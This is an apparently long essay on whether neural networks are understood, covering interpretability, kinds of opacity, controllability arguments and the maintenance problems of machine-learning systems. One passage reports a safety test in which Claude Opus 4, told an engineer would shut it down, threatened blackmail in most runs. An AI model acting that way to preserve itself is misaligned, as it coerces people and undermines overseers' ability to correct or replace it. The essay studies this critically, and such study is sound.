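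Guest and colleagues could reply that anyone can tell A from B by reading six weights and three constants. They would be right about a network this small, and nothing in principle seems to prevent a similar reading of a larger one, but researchers have not managed it. As recently as August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) described interpreting networks with billions of parameters as "an unsolved problem". Zakai compares the situation with physics, where people knew how individual particles move long before they understood important facts about large collections of them. Connecting the two took a new branch of physics, statistical mechanics.

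Zakai also makes a more ambitious argument against Guest and colleagues' claim that networks "can only but provide correlations". He says that a large enough network with a middle layer can approximate any reasonable function, and that a network running in a loop can in principle carry out any algorithm that a computer can. As he partly admits, this argument is limited, because the theorems concern what some choice of weights could do. A given network may be too small, and nobody knows whether training explores more than a small part of the possibilities. Still, the theorems show that a network made of simple units need not be doing something simple. The only way to find out whether a particular trained network goes beyond correlations is to examine its internals.

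### Is the mystery only in the data?

Guest and colleagues admit one gap in people's understanding, which is the data that a model has compressed or stored. They compare networks to databases. When librarians digitise a collection and add a search language, the documents are still the interesting part, and neither the paper nor the search language needs explaining.

On this view, Pomerleau's ignorance was about his images, because he had not noticed how well the grass in them predicted the right steering. This is partly right, since he eventually fixed the fault by changing the images. But the images also contained lane markings, and a complete inventory of their contents would not have shown whether the network steered by the grass or the markings.

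Zakai makes the same point about compression. A model much smaller than its training data cannot store all of it, and there are many ways to compress it. A chess network might reduce every position to a count of the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This would be very lossy, since it treats any two positions with the same pieces alike, but it would also be an algorithm for judging positions that were not in the training data. Larger networks often play better than smaller ones trained on the same games, so the data alone cannot determine the result. Nobody wrote the network's equivalent of a library's search language, whereas people wrote the search language itself and know how it works.

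Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, offers another defence of the claim that we understand networks. In a 2023 piece for Communications of the ACM, she considered a network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled when its units do not stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, but she saw no reason why they should, since even a person may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head instead. Hill concluded that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that networks look mysterious only when people try to force the results into familiar concepts.

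She is right that an explanation need not use the concepts people started with, but it has to use some concepts. If no unit stands for a wet nose, we still have to say which properties of an image make the network answer "dog", however odd they are. Pomerleau found that a driving network relied on a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the view, which no driving instructor would have listed, and he could predict what would happen when it disappeared. Nobody can yet do the same for most of what a large network does, in familiar terms or any others.

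### Reading and rewriting the weights

In late 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argued that neural networks are "white boxes" in the sense that developers can read and overwrite every number in them, whereas brains are black boxes. They did not claim to know which algorithms networks use.

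Pope and Belrose compare controlling AI with bringing up children (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). They argue that if people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, they could use an optimisation algorithm to calculate exactly which changes would produce the behaviour they wanted. Since they can't, parents have only role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told just to rebel.

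As a claim about training, this is a serious argument. Gradient descent corrects every weight, whether or not anyone knows what that weight does. Parents and animal trainers have nothing comparable. Belrose added in a comment on Byrnes's post that developers can also cut a model's reasoning short, return the model to an earlier state and run many controlled experiments on it. Developers can do all of this without first explaining how the network works.

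Byrnes, tired of arguing with Belrose about the terms, proposed that everybody stop using both "black box" and "white box", and offered two statements he hoped all sides could accept. The first was that developers can view all the weights and activations of a language model and perform gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second was that a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably outputs "apple" rather than "banana" after a certain prompt might take decades of work. By contrast, engineers can usually work out fairly quickly why an aeroplane reliably pitches to one side in low air pressure, or why the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, behaves oddly.

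"Decades" was a guess. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected researchers to have a rigorous theory for such questions in less than ten years. A third suggested looking for the answer in the training data, by finding the examples that push the model towards "apple". None of them thought that being able to read the weights already answered the question.

Being able to change something is different from being able to explain it. As Byrnes points out, a plant breeder can produce a cabbage that needs less water and have no idea why its stalks are a strange colour. Conversely, anyone can understand a sundial carved into a stone wall, but nobody can adjust it. Neural networks are like the cabbage in that we can change them without being able to explain them, though they are much easier to change.

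ALVINN also shows the limits of access without an explanation. Gradient descent had complete access to the network's weights throughout training, and the network still learned to steer by the grass. Training gives developers strong control over whatever they measure, but not necessarily over what the network does elsewhere, where an explanation would be useful. Belrose and Pope could rightly reply that developers can measure a great deal. Their optimism depends on how well those measurements cover the cases that matter, and being able to read the weights doesn't settle that question.

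Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, go further. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, even though nobody can read out every neuron in a brain. They offer no measurement of this, but if it is even roughly true, lack of access to the networks' internals has not been the main obstacle to understanding them. They also give an example of an explanation that is correct but at an unhelpful level. An answer about quantum fields would not help someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, because that person wants to hear about gears.

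### Compiled programs and encrypted sums

In a 2022 essay, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more exact comparison, between a network's weights and a compiled computer program. Programmers write source code with names and comments that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of instructions for the processor. A line such as "if age is under 18, refuse" might become an instruction to compare the number at a certain memory address with 18 and jump elsewhere if it is smaller, and the words "age" and "refuse" may no longer appear.

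Neither the argument from construction nor the argument from access proves that a system is understood. Suppose somebody finds a large binary on an old disk, with no documentation. People designed the processor and know exactly how each instruction works. The finder can read every bit, change any of them and run the program one step at a time, but doesn't yet understand the program. A specialist in reverse engineering might need months to work out how it works.

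The comparison between weights and a compiled binary breaks down because the weights were never compiled from source code. A reverse engineer knows that somebody wrote the program, usually for reasons another programmer could follow, and can look for patterns typical of compilers and programmers. If the source code turns up, they can check their reconstruction against it. A trained network has no such original, so researchers can judge an account of it only by how well it fits what the network does. There is also no source text in which anyone could have drawn boundaries between modules, as Parnas's programmers could.

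A network is also easier to adjust than a binary, which favours Belrose and Pope, though it is probably harder to explain. Changing one bit of a binary may do nothing or may crash the program, and there is no general way to work out which bits to change to get a desired behaviour. Changing one weight slightly normally changes the output slightly, and gradient descent gives the direction in which to change it.

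Ruthenis writes in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* that, by default, people who look at a network learn little more about its algorithms than they would from a homomorphically encrypted computation without the key. Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with numbers that another party keeps secret. In a toy version, a shop wants an outside firm to add its takings of 12 and 30 without learning either figure. The shop adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and sends the firm 112 and 230. The firm returns 342, and the shop subtracts 300 to get 42. The firm has carried out every step of its calculation without learning how much the shop earned.

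The example shows that watching a calculation differs from understanding it, but it overstates the difficulty. The firm knows that the algorithm is addition and lacks only the data. The shop would have to encrypt the program as well as the figures to hide the algorithm. More importantly, people design encryption to resist analysis, and somebody holds the key, so an encrypted computation is a black box in the sense that someone is withholding its contents. Nobody designed a network's weights to conceal anything, and no key to them exists. Ruthenis concedes that researchers have extracted some insights from networks, which a good cipher would have prevented.

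He says that networks are black boxes relative to us, but not relative to the training algorithm, which works with every number in them. This distinction does help with the dispute over whether to call networks black or white boxes, because it shows that both descriptions are accurate. Belrose and Pope called them white boxes because of what the algorithm can do, and their critics called them black boxes because of what people cannot explain.

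One commenter on the post objected that by this standard people also fail to understand the weather, rocket exhaust and the immune system, yet they willingly fly in aeroplanes. Engineers cannot redirect exhaust once the rocket is burning, but they can design the rocket so that the exhaust goes where they want. Similarly, the commenter argued, developers can predict much about a language model from its training. For example, any model that plays chess well will have had plenty of chess in its training data. This is probably the best reason to think that "no idea" goes too far, because people can have useful general knowledge of how training shapes behaviour without being able to explain any particular output. Ruthenis replied that many people feel comfortable with AI because they assume that somebody wrote and understands it, as with other software, and that hearing it resembles the weather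 would not reassure them.

### A problem that somebody declared solved

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a 2023 briefing to the US President and a later statement to the UK Parliament, acknowledged that AI models had been described as black boxes but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm did not say which advancements. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

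Researchers who work on the question objected at once. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. "It's not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation," he said. Carmack said he had not proofread what he signed and called it "clearly incorrect", but added, "I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and conceded under pressure that it was not true. This account comes from committed opponents of the firm's position, but it rests largely on what the people involved said about their own statement.

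The firm wanted to defend open-source models, and it said that the supposed advances ensured their integrity. The mistake may have seemed plausible because open models are at least publicly available.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the now-standard statement of the opposite view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets a customer add a tip, because a human programmed it to. But when a generative model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He likened AI development to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, in which people set the conditions but not the exact structure that results.

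The contrast between neural networks and ordinary programs is mostly sound, although Joseph Weizenbaum complained about incomprehensible software half a century ago. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They claim its engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it. That may be an overstatement, but the engineers did write the program, whereas nobody wrote the weights of a chess network.

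This lack of understanding is unusual for a computer program, but Amodei overstated the point when he called it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Byrnes had already pointed out that doctors prescribe effective drugs whose workings nobody has explained. Amodei's own footnote lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes.

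### Does the label let companies off?

Amodei sells the systems that he says nobody understands, and this commercial interest makes some critics suspicious of such claims. In *The Black Box Myth*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025) argues that the AI industry uses the label "black box" to inspire awe at its products and to draw attention away from decisions its own staff made.

Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers supplied emails in which an engineer planned to shut the model down, along with hints that he was cheating on his wife. In 84 per cent of runs, the model produced text threatening blackmail. In connection with the test, the news site Axios described the inner workings of such models as a black box. Salvaggio replies that the result can be explained without a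 hidden inner life, because the testers wrote the shutdown threat, the engineer's secret and a prompt that left the model only two options.

Salvaggio then distinguishes interpretability from transparency. He accepts that nobody knows how networks "process all that math". But companies know what data they trained on, how they selected it, and how they alter a user's text before it reaches the model. They also know what is in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. In his account, the distinctive character of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came from a line in its system prompt about giving "truthful and based insights". Companies withhold facts like these but could disclose them at any time. A company that answers questions about them by saying that AI is a black box is using the difficulty of explaining the network as an excuse for keeping them secret.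 Salvaggio recalls that AI ethics campaigners originally used "black box" to complain about this kind of secrecy, such as banks not revealing how they automated loan decisions.

This argument is strong, and it doesn't require networks to be understood. Salvaggio weakens it by adding that the model in the blackmail test followed statistical patterns and did no ethical reasoning. That is a claim about the algorithm, which he has just agreed is opaque. The prompt explains why blackmail was a likely topic, but not which steps led to the threat or whether any of them deserve to be called reasoning, and sceptics know no more about those steps than enthusiasts do.

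### How much turns on the word "understand"

Much of the dispute between Guest and colleagues and Zakai would disappear if people banned the word "understand" along with the two box words that Byrnes wanted to ban. Both sides agree that people know a network's purpose and its arithmetic, and neither claims to have a full account of the steps in between. Zakai says that Guest and colleagues' use of the word is not wrong, and that scientists also use it in other ways. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a player who learns an engine's search depth understands the engine better. Guest and colleagues seem to want a threshold, which people cross once they know how a system is put together and what it is for.

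Some substantive disagreements would remain after the ban. Guest and colleagues think that a trained network contains only correlations and stored data, whereas Zakai thinks that it may contain algorithms worth discovering. Research can show which of them is wrong about a given network. Belrose and Byrnes disagree about whether developers can control a system that they cannot explain. That disagreement is also substantive, because the answer affects how dangerous future systems will be. Philosophers have distinguished several kinds of opacity that the ordinary word covers, which helps to state such questions more precisely but doesn't answer them.

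Guest and colleagues also have a practical reason for wanting the stricter usage, which is that people sometimes argue that networks might be conscious because nobody understands them. Zakai shares the worry about that argument but objects to the inference rather than the premise. Nobody can say which algorithms a large network uses, but it does not follow that one of them is a mind. A person who denies the premise to block the conclusion also gives up the ordinary reason for studying a chess engine, which is to find out where it will blunder.

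## Are a network's inner workings only an implementation detail?

Scientists usually run a network to learn about something else, such as a disease or the weather, and for that purpose its algorithm may matter no more than the sorting method inside a library function. Sullivan (2022) defends roughly this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is weak evidence connecting it to the thing being studied, and that the network's opacity does not by itself prevent understanding. If she is right, scientists can often treat an unexplained network much as programmers treat an encapsulated module.

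### Factorials and checkerboards

Sullivan's argument depends on the difference between understanding a model and using it to understand something else. Her simplest example is a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A recursive program treats 4! as 4 × 3!, then 3! as 3 × 2!, and so on until it reaches 1, when it carries out the postponed multiplications. An iterative program counts from 1 to 4 and multiplies a running product by each number, which gives 1, 2, 6, 24. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can use the model to explain a climate pattern without knowing which program it contains.

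Sullivan calls this an implementation black box. Such boxes occur at many levels, because each step of an algorithm has smaller steps inside it. A programmer who has read the factorial code has probably never looked at how the computer multiplies. The hidden details matter if they change the results or if someone asks about the program itself, but not merely because they are hidden.

She makes an exception for the highest level, where people know only the inputs and outputs. Someone who has never heard of factorials learns very little from a box that turns 4 into 24 and 5 into 120, though the same box is harmless for someone who knows what factorials are.

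Her second example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. A player places two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moves a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. By the time no coin has to move, the two kinds have formed separate clusters. So a city could become segregated even if its residents had only a mild preference about their neighbours and no institution kept them apart. Seeing this doesn't require following any particular coin, and it makes no difference whether the board is real or a computer program.

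The model does not show why any actual city is segregated. For that, researchers need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan reports that about twenty years later they found some, though it was limited. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it, however well people understood the code.

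### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks, which have many layers. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, and raised predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of its developers. Sullivan thinks the network shows how such predictions are possible and suggests correlations for doctors to test. But it can't yet explain why a patient falls ill. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, though this should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may therefore have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than on signs of disease.

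The second network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking the look of a mole to cancer, so Sullivan thinks they can use this network to understand why a mole needs a biopsy and to explain this to patients. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each of two people, it correctly chose which of them was gay for 91 per cent of the pairs of men and 83 per cent of the pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. However, many of the features it used came from grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

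According to Sullivan, the three networks are equally opaque but provide very different amounts of understanding, so opacity cannot explain the difference. She attributes it to link uncertainty, which is lowest for the mole network and highest for the face network.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in every case. If three plants in the same dim room grow at different rates because people water them differently, it doesn't follow that plants can do without light. A better test would compare two networks that have equally good links, where someone has explained the inner workings of only one. A sceptic could add that doctors gained most of their understanding of moles before anyone trained a network on them. So the claim that opacity is harmless has to rest on the factorial and checkerboard examples, and on whether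 networks are really like them.

### What would the details be details of?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart develops an objection that he and a colleague first raised in a reply to Sullivan. They argued that a trained network, unlike a factorial routine, does not implement a simple, known function.

Take a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. The network might be said to implement either of two functions.

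One is the correct function, which gives each image the digit a competent reader would see in it. People know this function only through examples. The standard collection has 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing, and nobody has written down a rule that covers the rest. Even a very good network misreads some digits, so it doesn't quite implement this function. Programmers would call it a bug if a factorial routine gave the wrong answer for one number in a hundred.

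The other candidate is the function the network actually computes, mistakes included. The network matches this function perfectly, but only because we defined the function as whatever the network does. A user of a factorial routine needs to know only that it returns the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Nobody has a comparably short description of the network's function, and the only exact description available is the list of weights.

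Hoare's method of proving a routine correct requires two descriptions of the routine and a map between them. For the digit network, people have one description, the arithmetic, but not the other description or the map. Nobody has said what the weights implement, so it is premature to call them implementation details.

The checkerboard comparison fails for a similar reason. Nobody wrote a rule for the digit network, whereas Schelling wrote the rule about neighbours. His rule is a simple version of a familiar story about people who don't like being heavily outnumbered, and any program that follows it can be used to run his model.

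Sullivan argues that networks are not black boxes at the highest level. Developers know how they trained and tested a network, and they can draw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map can expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. This gives developers real knowledge, but much less than Schelling had. A saliency map shows how the output would respond to small changes in one image, and the map for a similar image may be quite different. Researchers have also found that some popular methods draw much the same map after the network's weights are scrambled, so those maps can't reveal much about what the network learned.

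Sullivan and her critics both accept that people who know what a component computes can often ignore how it does so, and that a model needs evidence connecting it to the world. They disagree about whether people who use a trained network know enough about what it computes to ignore how it does so. Sullivan thinks a general idea of what it computes, together with tools such as saliency maps, is enough. Her critics think this is enough for some purposes, such as finding hypotheses to test, but not for explaining why something happened.

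### Does the network contain an explanation?

In a later article, Beisbart asks what a scientist learns in the simplest case, where she trains a network, runs it and gets a correct prediction. One of his examples is a group of 32 networks that researchers trained on past weather, with almost no meteorological knowledge built in. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European physical model, and other networks have since beaten such models. If one of these networks correctly predicts a warm day, the question is whether the scientist now understands why the day was warm.

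Beisbart sets out conditions that he takes from several theories of understanding. The scientist needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must accept it, with good reason, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the wind had been weaker. To see whether the network provides an explanation, Beisbart writes its prediction as an argument:

- At the start, the measured conditions had the values x.
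- Later conditions depend on earlier ones in the way given by the network's function.
- Therefore, the later conditions have the values y.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which as it stands mentions no law of nature, cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation also turns x into y, through far more arithmetic than anyone could follow. But its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so they can replace the second premise with an informative one. This is why Beisbart sees the main obstacle as "the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of what the model does" rather than complexity.

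A network may contain a law of nature without anyone knowing it. In 2023, researchers reported that they had trained a network on the movements of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws, so they knew what kind of thing to look for. This is a little ungenerous, since they had not given the network the law of gravitation itself. Still, few scientists who train a network on medical records can start from a theory comparable to Newtonian mechanics.

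Sullivan could reply that all this is just more link uncertainty. Beisbart answers that scientists might have strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains anything that counts as an explanation. He allows that link uncertainty might cover the further question of whether an explanation found inside the network is true or merely possible, though he finds her definition unclear on this. His weather case comes close to providing the test that her three networks could not, because the link is good and an explanation is still missing.

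Beisbart and Sullivan are closer on less demanding uses of networks than their disagreement suggests. Beisbart describes a study in which climate researchers trained a model on the record of global temperatures and the influences on them. (The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, but he thinks a network could do the same job.) The model reproduced the observed warming only when the researchers included the human influences. Such a comparison can identify a cause without anyone looking inside the model, provided that the model gets the correlations right and the data include every relevant cause. It does not show how the cause produces its effect.

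In pure mathematics, a neural network can help produce a result that does not depend on the network's workings. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, so a connection seemed likely. They then calculated which measurements affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these, they formed a conjecture that they could try to prove by ordinary means. The validity of a proof does not depend on what happened inside the network, so the network's opacity does not weaken the theorem. However, the mathematicians used the network only to decide where to look. Scientists who present a network's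 output as a finding in its own right cannot disregard its workings so easily.

### Several kinds of opacity

Sullivan and Beisbart are both concerned with what people fail to know about a network. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things they can fail to know. She sets aside systems that companies keep secret and users who lack the training to read code, and asks what can still puzzle skilled people with full access. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a system follows. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. She argues that people can have any of the three without the others.

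Suppose the digit classifier has 30 middle units and 10 outputs, one for each digit, which gives it 23,860 weights and constants. It lacks functional transparency because its developers know the algorithm that trained it but not the procedure it learned. It might recognise a 7 by a horizontal bar that meets a slanting line, by the lack of ink in the lower left corner, or by something that has no name.

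Philosophers disagree about whether the developers have structural transparency. Creel says people can know how the code carries out the algorithm, at least in a smaller network, because they can trace every unit's response to an image. Duede, who uses her scheme, says networks lack structural transparency too, because it isn't clear how the weights carry out what the network has learned. Creel seems to mean the algorithm people wrote, the multiplying and adding that anyone can find in the code, while Duede seems to mean the procedure the network learned. Nobody can point to the weights that carry out that procedure until somebody has identified it.

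To illustrate a failure of run transparency, suppose instead that the developers trained the classifier on white digits against a black background, and a bank then feeds it scans of black digits on white. The bank could study the code and weights without finding the fault, but would see it by looking at the images from that run. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes, and software that predicts reoffending from arrest records, which reflect racial differences in who gets arrested.

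Creel's scheme barely covers where the weights came from. The philosopher Florian Boge, whose work Beisbart discusses, separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. For the digit classifier, the first concerns how thousands of small corrections led to these particular weights, and the second concerns what, if anything, the activation of a given middle unit has to do with the shapes of digits. Boge thinks the second kind hinders the use of networks to understand the world, because their internal quantities have no evident meaning in terms of the thing being studied. Beisbart largely agrees, but he adds that finding a meaningful quantity inside a network is not enough, because the network must also use that quantity to reach its prediction.

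Other philosophers define a similar pair of terms by what an expert could explain after inspecting a network. A network is *inference-opaque* if the expert cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if the expert cannot explain how the training data led to its weights. Size alone can produce inference-opacity. Even a decision tree, which is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, is too large for anyone to take in if it has a million questions. Small networks can still be training-opaque. Developers usually train networks on small batches of examples in random order, and a different order can lead to different weights. If nobody recorded the order, an expert may be unable to reconstruct how even a network with two weights got them.

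Size alone does not make large networks opaque. The Linux kernel is large too, but programmers have divided it into parts with stated purposes, so an engineer can ignore most of it while studying one part. Size is a problem mainly for people who have no higher-level description of the system, which is the gap that Beisbart identified.

### What encapsulation also hides

Ordinary encapsulation produces some of these kinds of opacity on purpose. A programming language, for example, hides the machine's instructions from the programmer. Creel points out that this can cause unnoticed errors. Python's ready-made integration functions accept many types of data but may not treat them all as the programmer expects. The function still returns a number, and nothing in the programmer's own code looks wrong. In another of her cases, scientists working on a dark energy survey ran the same calculation with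 two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, and comparing them uncovered coding errors that had gone unnoticed in the field.

Ordinary programs can also lose functional transparency without anyone deliberately hiding how they work. Programmers who join many smaller models into one large climate model often add *kludges*, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in climate science. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm in its description.

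The table compares the digit classifier with a well-documented sort function.

| Question | Sort function | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What does it guarantee? | The contract states it | Nothing; there are only test results |
| Which algorithm does it follow? | Callers may not know, but its authors do | Nobody knows |
| How do the parts carry out the algorithm? | Callers cannot see this, but programmers can read it in the code | Anyone can read the arithmetic, but nobody can relate it to the learned procedure |
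| What happened on this run? | Callers usually see only the result, but programmers can trace the steps | Developers can trace every number |
| Why are the details as they are? | Programmers chose them, though they may have forgotten why | Training set them, and usually nobody can reconstruct how |

People who call the sort function may know as little about its algorithm as the classifier's users know about theirs. In Creel's terms, both groups lack functional transparency. But the callers can do without the algorithm because they have a contract. Sullivan's climate scientist is in the same position as the callers, since she doesn't know which factorial program she is using but does know what a factorial is. Neither the classifier's users nor its developers have the algorithm or a contract.

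### Transparent and opaque at once

Duede writes that deep networks are fully transparent in a "straightforwardly mathematical sense", because people can inspect every weight and carry out every calculation. He also says it is impossible to know which algorithm a network follows. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, the summary of a recorded talk, treats much the same combination of transparency and opacity as a puzzle.

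The two statements would contradict each other only if they were about the same piece of knowledge. An ordinary calculation shows that they need not be. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a rule for the date of Easter. In the version for the years 1900 to 2099, which needs a correction in a few of them, the steps are:

- Divide the year by 19, by 4 and by 7, and call the remainders a, b and c.
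- Divide 19a + 24 by 30, and call the remainder d.
- Divide 2b + 4c + 6d + 5 by 7, and call the remainder e.
- Easter falls d + e days after 22 March.

For 2026, a is 12, b is 2 and c is 3. Then 19a + 24 is 252, so d is 12, and 2b + 4c + 6d + 5 is 93, so e is 2. Easter falls 14 days after 22 March, on 5 April.

Someone who has only these four lines knows what the rule is for and can check every number in it, but may have no idea why it works. The number d is how many days after 21 March the church's full moon falls, and e moves the date forward to a Sunday. Without that explanation, the person would not know which line to change if the church adopted a different lunar calendar.

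So Duede's two claims are compatible, but the second is too strong. He calls the algorithm unknowable because the network develops it during training, without a programmer. That explains why nobody knows the algorithm when training ends, but it does not rule out discovering it afterwards, as the researchers did when they recovered the law of gravitation from their network. To do the same for another network, researchers have to propose a higher-level description and then check whether the network works that way.

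## Can a network be used as a module whose insides do not matter?

Programmers routinely build neural networks into larger programs. They send the network an image or a question and receive an answer without needing to look at its weights, so a network can have an interface. To be an encapsulated module, it would also need a specification, and engineers would have to be able to replace one implementation with another and make changes that stay local. They can check for all of this from the outside, without first explaining how the network works.

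### A specification that nobody can write

In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and fellow Google engineers warned that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They blamed much of the expense on the erosion of boundaries between modules. They argued that programmers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic and have to rely on data instead, and that "the real world does not fit into tidy encapsulation." For example, nobody can write the postcondition of a pedestrian detector, because that would require writing down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

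This goes slightly too far, because people can sometimes specify a good answer without knowing how to find one. If a network proposes the factors of a large number, a two-line program can multiply them and reject a wrong answer. If it proposes chess moves, ordinary code can reject the illegal ones. In such cases, the network and the checking code together form a module with a contract, which the checking code supplies. But a legal chess move can still be terrible, and no such checking code exists for most of what people ask networks to do.

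### Changing anything changes everything

Changes to a model also don't stay local, which Sculley and colleagues summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When a model combines several input signals, changing one can alter how it uses all the others.

Suppose that a model estimates the temperature in a town from three thermometers. Each is typically wrong by one degree, and their errors are unrelated. Training will settle on something close to the average:

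estimate = ⅓x₁ + ⅓x₂ + ⅓x₃

The team in charge of the first thermometer then halves its typical error. The best weights are proportional to one divided by the square of the typical error, which is now 4 to 1 to 1. After retraining, the model becomes

estimate = ⅔x₁ + ⅙x₂ + ⅙x₃.

The weights on the second and third thermometers have halved, though nobody touched either instrument. A later fault in the first thermometer will also do twice as much damage as before.

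Leaving the model alone is no safer. If the first thermometer had always read three degrees too high, training would have learned to subtract one degree from the average. If the team then repaired the thermometer without telling anyone, every estimate would be one degree too low. Sculley and colleagues describe this case, in which an improvement to one part makes the whole system worse.

Anyone can read and explain these three weights, so the model isn't a black box in the sense of being unexplained, yet a change to it still doesn't stay local. The reason resembles Hyrum's law, which says that programmers come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Programmers do this by accident, but a training algorithm does it systematically, because it uses any regularity in its inputs that reduces the error, including faults in those inputs.

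Combining whole models causes similar trouble. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. The first is wrong on cases 1 to 3, the second on cases 4 to 6 and the third on cases 7 to 9. No two are wrong on the same case, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves the first model so that it is wrong only on cases 4 and 5. Its accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but it now shares its mistakes with the second model, and the accuracy of the vote falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

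Sculley and colleagues recommend wrapping black-box packages in a common interface, which makes it easier to try a different package. They also recommend access controls, so that other teams cannot start using a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Both measures are sensible, but programmers cannot use either to predict which results will change after a swap. Sculley and colleagues base their warnings on experience and did not measure how often such problems occur.

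### Models with the same score

Two sorting routines can replace each other because they meet the same contract. A network's closest equivalent to a contract is its test score. Developers train the network on a random portion of their data and count its correct answers on the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the score as a contract about average performance on future data of the same kind. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that meet this contract equally well, much as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions.

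To see how much the models might differ, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between copies, was about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

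The copies also disagreed where the contract applied, with any two giving different answers on an average of 16 per cent of the ordinary test photographs. A programmer who replaced one copy with another could expect roughly one answer in six to change, while the score stayed the same. On photographs of the same kinds of object in more varied settings, the copies disagreed about half the time. Copies of a larger, more accurate network disagreed less, on 6 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of the varied ones. A test score specifies only an average, so it does not determine the answer for each photograph as a sorting contract does for each list.

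D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in random choices at the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. This evidence is more limited, since it rests on ten networks and 287 images. If the result holds, a clinic with a new type of camera might get better or worse diagnoses depending on a random choice made during training.

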